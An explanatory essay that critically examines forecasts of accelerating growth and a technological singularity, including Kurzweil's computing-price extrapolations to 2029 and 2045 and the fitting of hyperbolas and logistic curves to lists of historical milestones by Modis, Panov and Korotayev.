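The modern figures are much better, but they fit neither reading well. Since 1960, output has fallen further behind the predictions of Roodman's model at each observation. Without the shocks, his equation reaches infinity in 2047 only if the economy was already growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year. A curve with the same exponent that matched this doubling would next double in 13 years, then 9, then 6, and would become infinite around 2060.

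Hanson's preferred model has a similar problem. If industry and farming contributed equally in 2020, growth should have been halfway between their two rates, or about 5.5% a year. Part of the gap between this figure and measured growth, but probably not all of it, comes from De Long's series, which adds growth for improvements in the quality of goods. Hanson's simpler alternative, a sum of four exponentials, has a final doubling time of 15 years, which is closer to measured growth.

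Roodman replies that steady growth is the greater puzzle. Standard growth models produce constant growth only if the economist assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away. Population is the most natural candidate for such an input, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. He argues that without a good theory of steady growth, we can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the accelerating curve, though he allows that they may be the start of a permanent slowdown.

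Growth may not even be exponential within an era. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The yearly gain stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, a pattern that resembles Hanson's modes with straight lines in place of exponentials. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that professional forecasts of productivity also follow the additive pattern.

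Kremer's model can also produce additive growth. In the version where each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology, growth is hyperbolic as long as better technology leads to more people. Once population stops growing, technology gains the same amount every year. This matches Philippon's findings only loosely, because the number of people doing research has not stayed constant. But it suggests that growth accelerated because new ideas supported more people, who then produced more ideas, and that falling birth rates broke this feedback loop. Past growth would then be a poor guide to the future unless something else restored the loop. Economists' models of AI as labour examine whether AI could do so.

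### A steady flow of inventions or a few great ones

Kremer's model treats inventions as interchangeable. The wheel and the printing press both add to the level of technology, A, and growth depends on how many such additions people make each year. New kinds of invention are therefore part of the trend, and an industrial revolution needs no special explanation once there are enough people. Roodman's model adds random shocks, which leave the timing to chance. Garfinkel recalls that when Roodman restarted his model in 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the simulated histories.

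Many historians find Kremer's model too simple. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China had perhaps thirty times as many people and similar technology. Garfinkel describes one explanation, by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which expanding trade raised British wages and made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Kremer's model can accommodate some of this. It doesn't predict that populous countries grow faster, since ideas spread across borders, and it allows inventiveness to vary with income and institutions. But if those differences determined when and where growth took off, population size explains less of the change.

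Hanson argued that only a handful of inventions, among thousands, change the pace of growth. He thought that a new growth mode might become possible only when the economy reached a certain size, density or level of technology. He suggested that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists may have started the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy took around a century to double. A future mode might likewise be visible early, as a small activity growing far faster than the rest of the economy.

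Roodman objects that Hanson's equation doesn't explain why a new mode appears. In the equation, each mode grows at its own fixed rate from the beginning, as if factories had already existed on a tiny scale two million years ago.

Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's critique, took a position between the two views. In his account, each invention brings large gains to its first users and smaller gains to later ones, until everyone who can benefit has it. Growth looks smooth when such inventions come close together and stalls when they are far apart. A great invention may also have little effect on total output at first. In 1300, even an astonishing advance in manufacturing would hardly have changed it, because most people farmed.

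The two readings disagree more about the past than about the future. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump are probably better than even, though lower than a hyperbola implies. Roodman points out that a series of Hanson's modes could also lead to a singularity. If the next mode doubled the economy every two weeks and lasted eight doublings, it would end in four months, and another hundredfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to a few hours. Hanson projected only one more mode, and expected growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of its arrival.

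## Ray Kurzweil's extrapolation of computing power

Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode relied partly on estimates of when an ordinary computer would match the human brain. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and later joined Google, based his whole account on such estimates. He measures progress mainly by how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys. Extending that curve, he expects machines to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to arrive by 2045. The 2029 date looks far more plausible now than when he proposed it. The 2045 date has much weaker support, because it depends on computing getting cheaper at an ever faster rate, and recent figures show no such acceleration.

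### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage produces better methods, which help to produce the next stage sooner. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which speeds up its progress further. Progress in any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but Kurzweil argues that a new technology then takes over and continues the overall trend.

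Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They range from electromechanical tabulators like those of the 1890 US census, through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. In an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), he stressed that neither the world wars nor the Depression had disturbed the trend.

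Engineers have replaced the main computing technology four times, which is decent evidence that they can do it again but doesn't guarantee that the next replacement will be ready in time. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to succeed it. Flat silicon chips are still the basis of computing, and much of the recent improvement came from redesigning them for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the raw speed of graphics chips rose by only about 20% a year, with further gains from specialised circuits and less precise arithmetic.

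The law has also become narrower. In 2001 it applied to "all of technology", and Kurzweil supported it with data on computing and a plot of historical milestones. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that he picked examples that fit and left out the many technologies that didn't. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he describes it as a law about information technologies. That version is easier to defend, but it gives little support to other parts of his forecast. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, which depends on medicine and very small machines as well as cheap computing.

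### Knowledge, speed and money

Kurzweil's equations use V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

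But his data seemed to grow faster than that. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He therefore added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V. If N = e^(gt), and k stands for c₁c₂, then

dW/dt = k e^(gt) W

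Starting from W = 1, the solution is

W = exp((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

This is a double exponential, a curve whose percentage growth rate grows exponentially. If knowledge starts out growing at 10% a year and spending doubles every decade, knowledge will be growing at 20% a year after ten years and 40% after twenty.

The solution printed in the essay is different. It has the form (C^(at))^(bt), which is just C^(abt²), so its growth rate rises in a straight line. Sandberg's survey repeats the mistake. It doesn't undermine the argument, since the equations really do lead to a double exponential, and so does the curve Kurzweil fitted to his data:

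calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours in 1900, about one per second in 1950 and 2.5 billion per second in 2000. The doubling time falls from four years in 1900 to just over one year in 2000 and less than eleven months in 2025.

### Why he rejects an infinite value

A double exponential rises extremely fast but is finite at every date, as Kurzweil intends. He calls "singularity" a metaphor, and in the *Epilogue* (2005) to his second book on the subject he estimated the computing capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, which is enormous but "decidedly finite".

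Kurzweil defended his choice of curve in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had proposed equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. In his reply, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify making the growth of knowledge proportional to its size raised to a power greater than 1. He suggested size times the logarithm of size instead, and argued from the value of a network. Doubling the number of internet users doesn't make the internet twice as useful to each of them. He thought its value to one person rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes the total value n log n. Under Metcalfe's law, a rival rule of thumb, the total value is n², which would produce a hyperbola in a growth equation.

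This is the equation dA/dt = A log(A), which Ord uses as his example of super-exponential growth without a singularity. The network argument supports it only by analogy, because the usefulness of a network to its members differs from the speed at which knowledge grows. The result is also fragile, since Ord points out that raising the logarithm to any power above 1, even 1.01, brings back the finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's other reason, that infinite information seemed too unlikely, repeats the economists' objection to hyperbolic growth and is no stronger here.

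Sandberg raises a more serious problem. Kurzweil's model assumes that spending on computing grows at a steady rate, whatever happens to knowledge. But better technology makes the economy richer and computing more worth buying, so spending should rise too. Kurzweil's own statement of the law includes this effect, but his equation leaves it out. If spending grew in proportion to knowledge, the model would become dW/dt = kW², whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

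Sandberg writes that any positive feedback of this kind would have that effect, which is slightly too strong. Eliminating time from Kurzweil's solution gives

dW/dt = W(k + g log W)

Kurzweil's curve also describes what happens if each doubling of knowledge adds a fixed amount to spending. The curve becomes hyperbolic if each doubling instead raises spending by a fixed percentage, however small. A percentage seems the more natural assumption for an economy, so Kurzweil's equations stay finite mainly because of how he chose to model spending.

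### Computing prices since 2001

Kurzweil's own later figures don't show the continued shrinking of doubling times that he predicted in 2001. In 2024 he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that computing power per dollar was doubling about every sixteen months, compared with the twelve months he gave in 2001. The New Republic's *The Prophet* gives his figure for the whole period as a 20-quadrillion-fold increase in 80 years, which works out to one doubling about every eighteen months. The 2024 book describes the graph as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth without the second exponential of the 2001 curve.

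Independent estimates of the growth rate are a little lower than Kurzweil's. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 21 months, while Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months would require growth of 68% a year. The two measures differ because Epoch averages over the chips that companies bought, while Kurzweil plots the best machine available at each date. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch's data for a similar index and notes that the index leaves out improvements in software.

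The claim that more money follows has proved much more accurate. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper chips account for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the rest must come from using more chips and running them for longer. *Our latest work* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Companies are spending this much because AI has improved, which supports Sandberg's view that the feedback loop should include money.

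### How he arrives at 2029

To predict when machines will reach human level, Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his extrapolation, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023.

The estimate depends on a guess about which features of a brain matter. If a single connection does something more complicated than one calculation at a time, the true figure could be much higher. Kurzweil replies that such errors hardly affect the date, because on a curve that doubles every sixteen months, a tenfold error shifts it by less than four and a half years. He is right about a tenfold error, but a thousandfold error would shift the date by more than thirteen years.

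The hardware is behind this schedule. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second, a measure in which an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight. After adjusting for inflation, that falls short of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain by a factor of about eight if each bit-operation counts as a calculation, and about sixty if each 8-bit operation does. At Epoch's growth rate, $1,000 would buy his target amount of computing some time between 2031 and 2036. AI chips are a fair basis for comparison because Kurzweil assumed that cheap hardware suited to neural networks would do most of the computing.

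Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he says computers powerful enough to simulate a brain would exist by 2020, before scientists had finished working out the brain's methods. He allowed roughly another decade for that work, which leads to 2029.

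The software forecast is the weakest part of Kurzweil's argument for 2029. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, traces this forecast to his claims that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. But a database can double in size without a matching gain in understanding of the brain. AI Impacts also notes that he shows software improving fast in some sense, but doesn't compare its pace with that of hardware or measure it in years.

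### How he arrives at 2045

In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dated the singularity by comparing the computing power people produce in a year with the combined power of all human brains. He now used a rounder figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. The table follows the steps AI Impacts identified.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power of $1,000 of computing, early 2030s | 10¹⁷ per second | extrapolated from measured prices |
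| World spending on computing | $10¹¹ a year in 2005, $10¹² by 2030 | rough estimate, then assumption |
| New capacity each year, early 2030s | 10²⁶ per second | the two figures above, multiplied |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ per second | assumed: 10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ each |
| Power of $1,000 of computing, mid-2040s | 10²⁶ per second | extrapolated |
| New capacity each year, mid-2040s | 10³⁵ per second | multiplied again |
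| Level that counts as a singularity | a billion times all human brains | chosen |

Only past prices and, more roughly, past spending have been measured. The table also shows how much the date depends on the missing acceleration. Kurzweil's date requires computing to become a billion times cheaper between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which takes thirty doublings, one every five or six months. At sixteen months each, they would take forty years, and at Epoch's rate about fifty-two, which would move the date to the 2070s or 2080s. Kurzweil also gave a figure for the early 2030s that was a thousand times higher, to allow for specialised chips and borrowed computing power. From there, sixteen-month doublings would reach the target around 2060. Spending ten times as much money would bring the date forward by only about four and a half years.

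The final step in Kurzweil's extrapolation is choosing how much computing power counts as a singularity. He said that matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not yet be a profound enough change, but that exceeding them a billion times would be. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the earlier event would not be disruptive, and suggests that the billionfold level makes more sense as an upper limit, by which something dramatic should already have happened. The 2024 book keeps the date of 2045 but says people will by then have extended their minds "many millions-fold". Since the target shrank this much without changing the date, it has little to do with the calculation.

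Critics also object more generally that an exponential curve has no special date. On a graph from 2000 to 2020, a quantity that doubles every year stays in the bottom sixteenth until 2016 and then shoots up. On a graph that runs to 2040, the sudden rise comes after 2036, and the earlier rise looks flat. The bend comes from the choice of axes. Kurzweil sometimes writes as if it were real, as in 2024, when he placed the early 2020s at the start of the "sharply steepening part" of the curve.

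Kurzweil answers that the break exists only from a human point of view. In his 2001 essay, he writes that the mathematics contains no rupture, and that the singularity is the stage at which progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. This is a fair reply, because a smooth curve can cross a meaningful threshold, such as the melting point of a steadily warming block of ice. But the date then depends entirely on the threshold chosen, and a billion is no better justified than a thousand.

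### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the inference that faster hardware would lead to human-level intelligence. They argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, which does not grow the way chip speeds do. The further scientists go into a complicated natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, so each advance becomes harder to make. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They doubted that a singularity would arrive by 2045, and added that a law of accelerating returns only describes past trends, which may not continue.

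Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. He answered the last point by arguing that regular behaviour can emerge from unpredictable parts, as when the pressure of a gas follows a simple law although nobody can track its molecules. His reply to the main point was that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. The brain's detail would then come from repeating and adjusting a few basic patterns. He also denied that software improves slowly. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve one standard planning problem fell from 82 years to one minute, a 43-million-fold gain. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

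The genome argument proves less than Kurzweil wanted, since a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. His point about algorithms was stronger and has held up in AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving the same benchmark performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, far faster than better chips alone can explain. It also finds that the cost of running the benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because the best results need larger models that do more reasoning. The same computing power can yield different levels of intelligence, so hardware trends alone can't predict when machine intelligence will arrive.

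Kurzweil and Allen both expected progress to depend on understanding the mind, but it mostly didn't. Language models gained their abilities from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, while neuroscientists remained far from a full account of the brain. Kurzweil was closer than Allen, because his 2001 essay also mentioned training massively parallel neural networks and having computers read all of the world's literature, although he considered copying the brain more compelling. The complexity brake may still matter for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast, because linking human minds to machines requires detailed knowledge of brains.

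### His record and the 2029 forecast

Kurzweil often cites his record of past predictions as a reason to trust his later ones. In 2010 he graded 147 of them and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He and his admirers usually quote a success rate of 86%, which counts the first two groups as correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

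Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the most careful of these assessments. He split Kurzweil's 1999 description of the year 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated roughly half as true or weakly true. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions from the same book about 2019. Volunteers gave more than half of these the lowest rating, false, and rated only about a quarter as true or weakly true.

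Getting half of such specific predictions right ten years ahead is respectable, but far below 86%. The decline in accuracy at twenty years is more worrying for a forecast made forty years ahead. Many of the misses were too optimistic about how quickly people would adopt a technology, which a price curve does not show. For example, Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast may turn out to be his best. He first made it in 1999, predicting that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, has bet against him. Under their rules, which are much stricter than usual, three judges each question the machine and three human rivals for two hours apiece. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University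 of California, San Diego, ran a test with five-minute conversations, in which people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. That result would not settle the bet, which runs until 2029.

Other forecasters' predictions have moved closer to Kurzweil's. According to him, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s when he began his 2024 book, reached 2029 in May 2022, and was later as early as 2026. As of late 2026, a machine looks likely to pass even the strict test by his deadline. He has also made a stronger claim, which *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, so it is much less certain.

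If Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 comes true, it would support his general expectation that cheap computing would make machines intelligent within a few decades, but it would give less support to the calculation behind the date. He expected brain-scale hardware for $1,000, followed by software copied from the brain, and neither arrived on schedule. Instead, companies built a smaller number of very expensive systems by spending far more on computing than his equations allowed for.

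## Milestones of cosmic history and the dates fitted to them

In addition to computing prices, Kurzweil used a 2005 plot of major turning points in cosmic and human history, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, to argue that they arrive ever faster. Other researchers have used similar lists to calculate when a singularity will come, or when change will start to slow. The method needs only a list of dated events, not figures for population, output or chips, so the results depend heavily on which events the researcher picks.

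### How shrinking gaps give a date

If one turning point occurs in year 0 and the next in year 900, and each later gap is a third of the one before, the gaps are about 900, 300, 100, 33 and 11 years. The turning points then fall in the years 0, 900, 1200, 1300, 1333 and 1344. The gaps never add up to more than 1,350 years, however many there are, so infinitely many turning points would occur before the year 1350, the date of the singularity.

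If each gap is 1/α of the one before, the date is

last event + last gap / (α − 1)

In the example α is 3, and the gap from 1200 to 1300 gives 1300 + 100/2 = 1350.

Each gap in the example is also two-thirds of the time left until 1350. The number of turning points per year, y, therefore rises as the remaining time shrinks:

y = C / (t\* − t)

Here t\* is the singular date and the constant C is 1.5 in this case. This is the hyperbola that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to population, but here it describes the pace of events. If you plot the pace against each event's number in the sequence instead of its year, it triples at every step, which is exponential growth. Writers who call the pattern exponential may therefore mean the same thing as those who call it hyperbolic.

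### Modis's milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compiled the list that Kurzweil used. He collected 302 dates from thirteen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and one of his own. He divided time into intervals that get longer further back, each chosen to contain one cluster of dates, and treated each cluster as a single "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the big bang through the origin of life, stone tools and writing to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

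Modis wanted to measure the growth of complexity, for which no agreed unit exists. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 are equally important. It follows that

complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

Complexity in this sense is just the pace of events. The definition also means nobody can know how much complexity a milestone added until the next one arrives.

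He then fitted two curves to the pace, using the milestone's number, x, in place of the date. On the exponential curve, each gap is about 1/2.1 of the one before. The other curve is the growth rate of a logistic:

pace = Mα / ((1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀))))

In this formula, M is the ceiling on total complexity and α sets the steepness. The pace rises almost exponentially at first, peaks at x₀ and then falls as steeply as it rose. The best fit put x₀ at 27.89, just before the internet. Modis converted this value to a date of about 1990. The table gives the forecasts from both curves in the version he published in 2012.

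| Future milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential curve predicts a milestone every six days by 2022, and infinitely many within another year. If change follows the logistic curve instead, its rate peaks during the lifetimes of people born in the 1940s.

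Modis preferred the logistic because it fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and because he found the exponential absurd. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) he conceded that the better fit was a weak argument. The better fit depends largely on one gap between milestones. His exponential curve implies that the next milestone after those of about 1950 (nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA) should have come about 29 years later, but the one he chose, the internet, came 45 years later by his dating. If he had counted the microprocessor of 1971 as the next milestone, that gap would have shown no slowdown.

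The data are also thinnest for the last hundred years. Modis included his own list partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century. When a milestone appeared in only one timeline, as those of the last hundred years did, he had no spread of dates from which to estimate an error, so he assigned it an average error.

### The same list as acceleration

Kurzweil plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On this plot, Modis's milestones lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil presented as evidence of continuing acceleration towards a singularity. He didn't fit an equation to the milestones.

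The Russian physicist Alexander Panov calculated a date from a separate list of twenty "phase transitions". The list begins with the origin of life four billion years ago, includes the Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools, farming, the first empires and the information revolution of 1950, and ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Panov found that each gap between transitions was on average 1/2.67 as long as the one before and that the series converged on 2004.

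Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to both lists. He got singularity dates of 2029 for Modis's milestones and 2027 for Panov's, with C close to 2 in both cases. When C is 2, turning points come once every thousand years when the singularity is 2,000 years away, and once a century when it is 200 years away. He was struck by how close both dates were to 2026.87, the date given by von Foerster and his colleagues.

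Korotayev nevertheless expects a slowdown. World population stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the singular date, and he thinks technology and the economy have also begun to slow. He therefore interprets the date as a sign that the pace of change is passing its peak. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), Akop Nazaretyan instead expects a crucial turning point for the planet near the middle of the century, and writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers reached this result independently. Korotayev disputes this account because the Australian, Graeme Snooks, never calculated a singularity, Kurzweil made no formal extrapolation of the milestones, and Panov's date was 2004.

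Modis, Kurzweil and Korotayev drew different conclusions from almost the same list, although the version Korotayev analysed omits the big bang and has 27 milestones. The hyperbola does not predict what happens after its singular date. The logistic curve predicts a slowdown only because Modis chose an equation with a ceiling.

### Modis's reply to Kurzweil

Modis objected to Kurzweil's use of his data and called the case for a singularity a kind of pseudoscience. His main argument was that natural growth never stays exponential but follows an S-curve. He tried to estimate how much growth remains when a trend begins to transform society, the stage that Kurzweil calls the knee of the curve. An S-curve that has reached 13% of its ceiling already differs from the matching exponential by 15%, which most people would notice. In three examples (American oil production, Moore's law and world population),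 Modis placed the knee between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. Growth from there would be at most about fourteenfold, too little for a singularity.

This estimate is circular because Modis chose where to put each knee. A trend can also transform society while still at a tiny fraction of its ceiling. His S-curves for shorter trends show how easy it is to set a ceiling too low. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about 33% of the population, at least for a decade or so, but more than two-thirds of people worldwide are now online.

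Modis's better argument was that milestones predicted by the exponential curve had not appeared. One was due around 2009, and in 2012 he saw no obvious candidate. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that those due in 2015 and 2018 had not appeared either. This is a real test of the curve, although Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone. A supporter of Kurzweil might have nominated the smartphone or the revival of neural networks.

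In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepted a new milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023. It came 28 years after the internet, whereas his logistic curve had implied a gap of 38 years and the exponential curve about 13. The logistic curve was closer, but AI still arrived ten years earlier than it implied. Under his definition of complexity, this early arrival also increased the amount of complexity that the internet had added.

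Modis then fitted a new curve to 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. He drew them from 128 dates, some of which came from a ChatGPT list that he had edited. The peak moved from just before the internet to between the internet and AI, closer to AI. The new curve puts the next milestone of similar importance between 2050 and 2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) suggests that this milestone may combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and will add less complexity than AI. Modis describes the milestone method as a rough guide and leaves open whether the acceleration will end. A development as important as AI in the 2030s would count strongly against his curve.

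### What a near-perfect fit is worth

Korotayev's hyperbolas explain about 99.9% of the variation in the pace of events on both lists. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any list of this kind would fit well. The gap between an event a million years ago and the next event on the list must be less than a million years. In Modis's list, every gap except the last is between a third and three-quarters of the time then remaining until 2000. Relative to the remaining time, some gaps are more than twice as long as others, but a factor of two is barely visible on a graph that runs from ten billion years down to five years.

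The hyperbola would also fit randomly scattered dates well, as long as each tenfold stretch of time contained about the same number of them. With as many events as Modis used, it would typically explain around 97% of the variation. The real lists fit better because their events are more evenly spread, partly because Modis chose buckets that get longer further back in time and hold one cluster each.

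The fit also constrains the date only weakly. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2060 increases the time between the fall of Rome and the singularity by about 2%, and the time since the Cambrian explosion by less than a ten-thousandth of a percent. Only the last few events are useful for distinguishing between the two dates, so a list covering billions of years gives no more precise a forecast than a list of the last few centuries.

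### How independent the lists are

Korotayev writes that he seriously doubted these calculations when he first saw them and had many complaints about the events and their dates. He changed his mind because Modis and Panov, working separately, had arrived at nearly the same curve. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources in English, while most of Panov's thirty sources were Russian works, and they had no source in common. Their lists of milestones also differ a great deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, with few close matches.

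This shows that neither copied the other, but it's weak evidence for a law of evolution. If two quite different sets of events give the same curve, many other sets probably would too. The curve may then come from the authors' shared habit of choosing a few events from each scale of time and stopping at the present.

The thirteen timelines in Modis's collection are less independent of one another than Panov's list is of Modis's. Modis acknowledged in 2012 that he had supplied the dates for Boyer's list, and that both it and his own list were heavily biased by the others. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period. The remaining authors covered their own specialities, so an event on a biologist's list might not have appeared on one covering all of cosmic history.

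Korotayev's best defence uses evidence from outside the lists. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one turning point in human history and the next, while the gaps between turning points shrank by about the same factor. The pace of turning points would then be proportional to the number of people, much as in Kremer's model of invention. Population growth is therefore a plausible cause of the milestones, at least since humans appeared. But the ancient population figures may rest on the assumption that population jumped after great inventions, in which case the agreement is partly a result of that assumption.

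### Schmidhuber's memory argument

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed milestones and then explained why readers should distrust the list. He set the convergence at 2040 and counted back in human lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. Every milestone fits this pattern to within about 10%. Modern humans began to spread from Africa across the world 512 lifetimes before 2040, farming began 128 lifetimes before, and writing began 64 before. The Renaissance came eight lifetimes before 2040, the first industrial steam engines four, and the first commercial computers and spacecraft one.

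Schmidhuber pointed out that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see 2040, which might have led him to notice patterns that suited him. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on the arrival of printing in Europe around 1444, Columbus reaching America 48 years later, and the Reformation beginning about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540.

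He suggested that such patterns may come from the way people remember. Perhaps societies give equal space in memory to the periods from two to four, four to eight, and eight to sixteen lifetimes ago. A history book with one chapter for each period would cover eight lifetimes in the first chapter, four in the next, and two in the last. The intervals between the chapters' starting dates would halve, and the dates would converge on the reader's own time, even if the pace of events had never changed.

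Schmidhuber's suggestion implies that lists made later should converge on later dates. The shift in Modis's peak towards AI fits this, though one case is weak evidence. The argument applies less directly to prehuman events, which are known from rocks and fossils. But older traces are scarcer too, and someone still has to choose which ones matter.

Modis had raised the same possibility about his own milestones in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He doubted that people in a thousand years would have heard of either. Modis wrote that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

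By 2025 Schmidhuber was less worried. He argued that the few greatest events in 700,000 years should survive in memory, and that people recognised the importance of the internet and AI at once. His fit also depends mainly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward, a period too short for a great turning point to have been forgotten. These arguments address the concern that older events were forgotten better than the concern that recent ones are overrated. People in 1525 were also quick to see recent events as important, and Schmidhuber notes that most of what they valued is now forgotten.

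Human history has accelerated even if the memory argument is right. Population, output and the number of inventions all grew far faster after 1800 than in the Stone Age, and the evidence for that doesn't come from lists of milestones. The memory argument undermines the narrower claim that the lists reveal an exact curve ending at a particular date.

### Models that move in steps

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* tries to explain the milestones with a theory of combinatorial innovation, in which new things come from combining existing ones. Three elements allow seven combinations, counting each element on its own, ten allow 1,023, and twenty allow more than a million. The paper assumes that a combination of i elements succeeds with a probability proportional to αⁱ, so larger combinations succeed less often. If M elements exist, the pace of innovation is then roughly

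dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the pace by 1 + α. The gaps shrink by a constant factor, as in the simple example, and the pace follows a hyperbola. The best fits give an α of 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's.

This is a plausible account of tools or molecules, but it's harder to see how the first flowering plants and the extinction of the dinosaurs could combine to produce later milestones. The paper says that no specific mechanism for these transitions is known, so it counts every combination.

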